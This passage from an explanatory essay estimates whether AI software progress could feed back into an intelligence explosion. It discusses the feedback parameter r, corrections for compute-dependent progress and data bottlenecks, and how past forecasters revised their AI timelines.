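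Leaving out progress that comes only from training larger models lowers r and makes an explosion less likely. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, which the post says "could very plausibly block" an explosion. The table applies both corrections to the whole range.

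| Correction | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 58% |
| Software progress is 10× a year instead of 3× | 2.5 | 92% |
| Progress is half as fast with constant compute | 0.6 | 27% |
| Both | 1.3 | 60% |

The corrections almost cancel with these numbers, but either could be much larger or smaller. Without the correction for faster progress, the median r falls below 1 if more than about 17% of the measured progress depends on growing compute. With that correction, the threshold is about 60%. The calculation assumes that Forethought's range is based entirely on the 3× figure and doesn't already allow for scale.

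Halving r greatly slows progress. Suppose AI systems do all the research, their output grows in proportion to software efficiency, and extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1 in the research equation given earlier). Each doubling of efficiency then takes 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, but 59% more if r is 0.6. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take about six months with the higher r and 14 years with the lower one.

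Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at roughly 15%. He doubts that researchers could easily find enough new ideas to escape the limit on compute, since they would probably have found them already. But he notes that the limit may be weaker if most progress comes from better training data, because developers might improve data without larger training runs.

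Training data may also become harder to improve once AI systems surpass human experts. Forethought argues that developers have so far improved data mainly by selecting the best human writing or paying experts to write more. AI systems that surpass those experts would have to create better examples from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping acceleration, because every later step would be harder by roughly the same factor. If each step takes 50% longer, a step that would have been faster than the one before it is still faster. In the research equation, this lowers the constant θ and leaves r unchanged. However, r would fall too if the difficulty kept rising with capability, and nobody has yet measured how hard it is to improve data beyond the level of human experts.

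### The case against a large discount

Trend studies use the scores of finished models, so a forecaster who halves a trend study's rate of progress because most papers in some field had weak baselines would be correcting an error that such studies mostly avoid.

Trend studies also miss real gains, especially from training after pretraining. According to Ho's survey, Davidson and colleagues found that individual techniques of this kind usually improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would. By another estimate, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of about 10× on some tests. A single 10× gain spread over six years would multiply a yearly rate by 1.47, though reasoning models also cost more to run.

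Estimates based on published methods miss the methods that companies keep private. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction stops at 2023 and includes only the innovations they could test or find in the literature. Its figure of 1.09× a year with constant compute is therefore a poor central estimate for companies that have kept improving their methods in private.

Fixed targets can also understate progress. The 44× leaves out what AlexNet achieved, and Hernandez and Brown infer that efficiency on a capability may often improve faster before any system has reached it. GATE, by contrast, suggests that progress may be faster on capabilities that models already have. They disagree partly because Hernandez and Brown count the compute an old method would have needed to do something it had never done.

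Overall capability has not slowed either. According to the AI Futures Project's August 2026 figure, the index was still rising quickly, at 15 points a year. The Rosetta Stone study had found that capability growth nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although its method often detected accelerations in simulated data that had none. A rising index rules out a software slowdown large enough to outweigh growth in compute, but it can't show how much of the rise came from software.

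Past forecasters have erred in both directions. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines originally gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. She had lowered her estimate of software progress, partly to allow for researchers aiming at benchmarks. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that she underestimated this progress, which made her date more than a decade too late. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, moved his median for a superhuman coding system from a model's December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown errors in the model. By August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.
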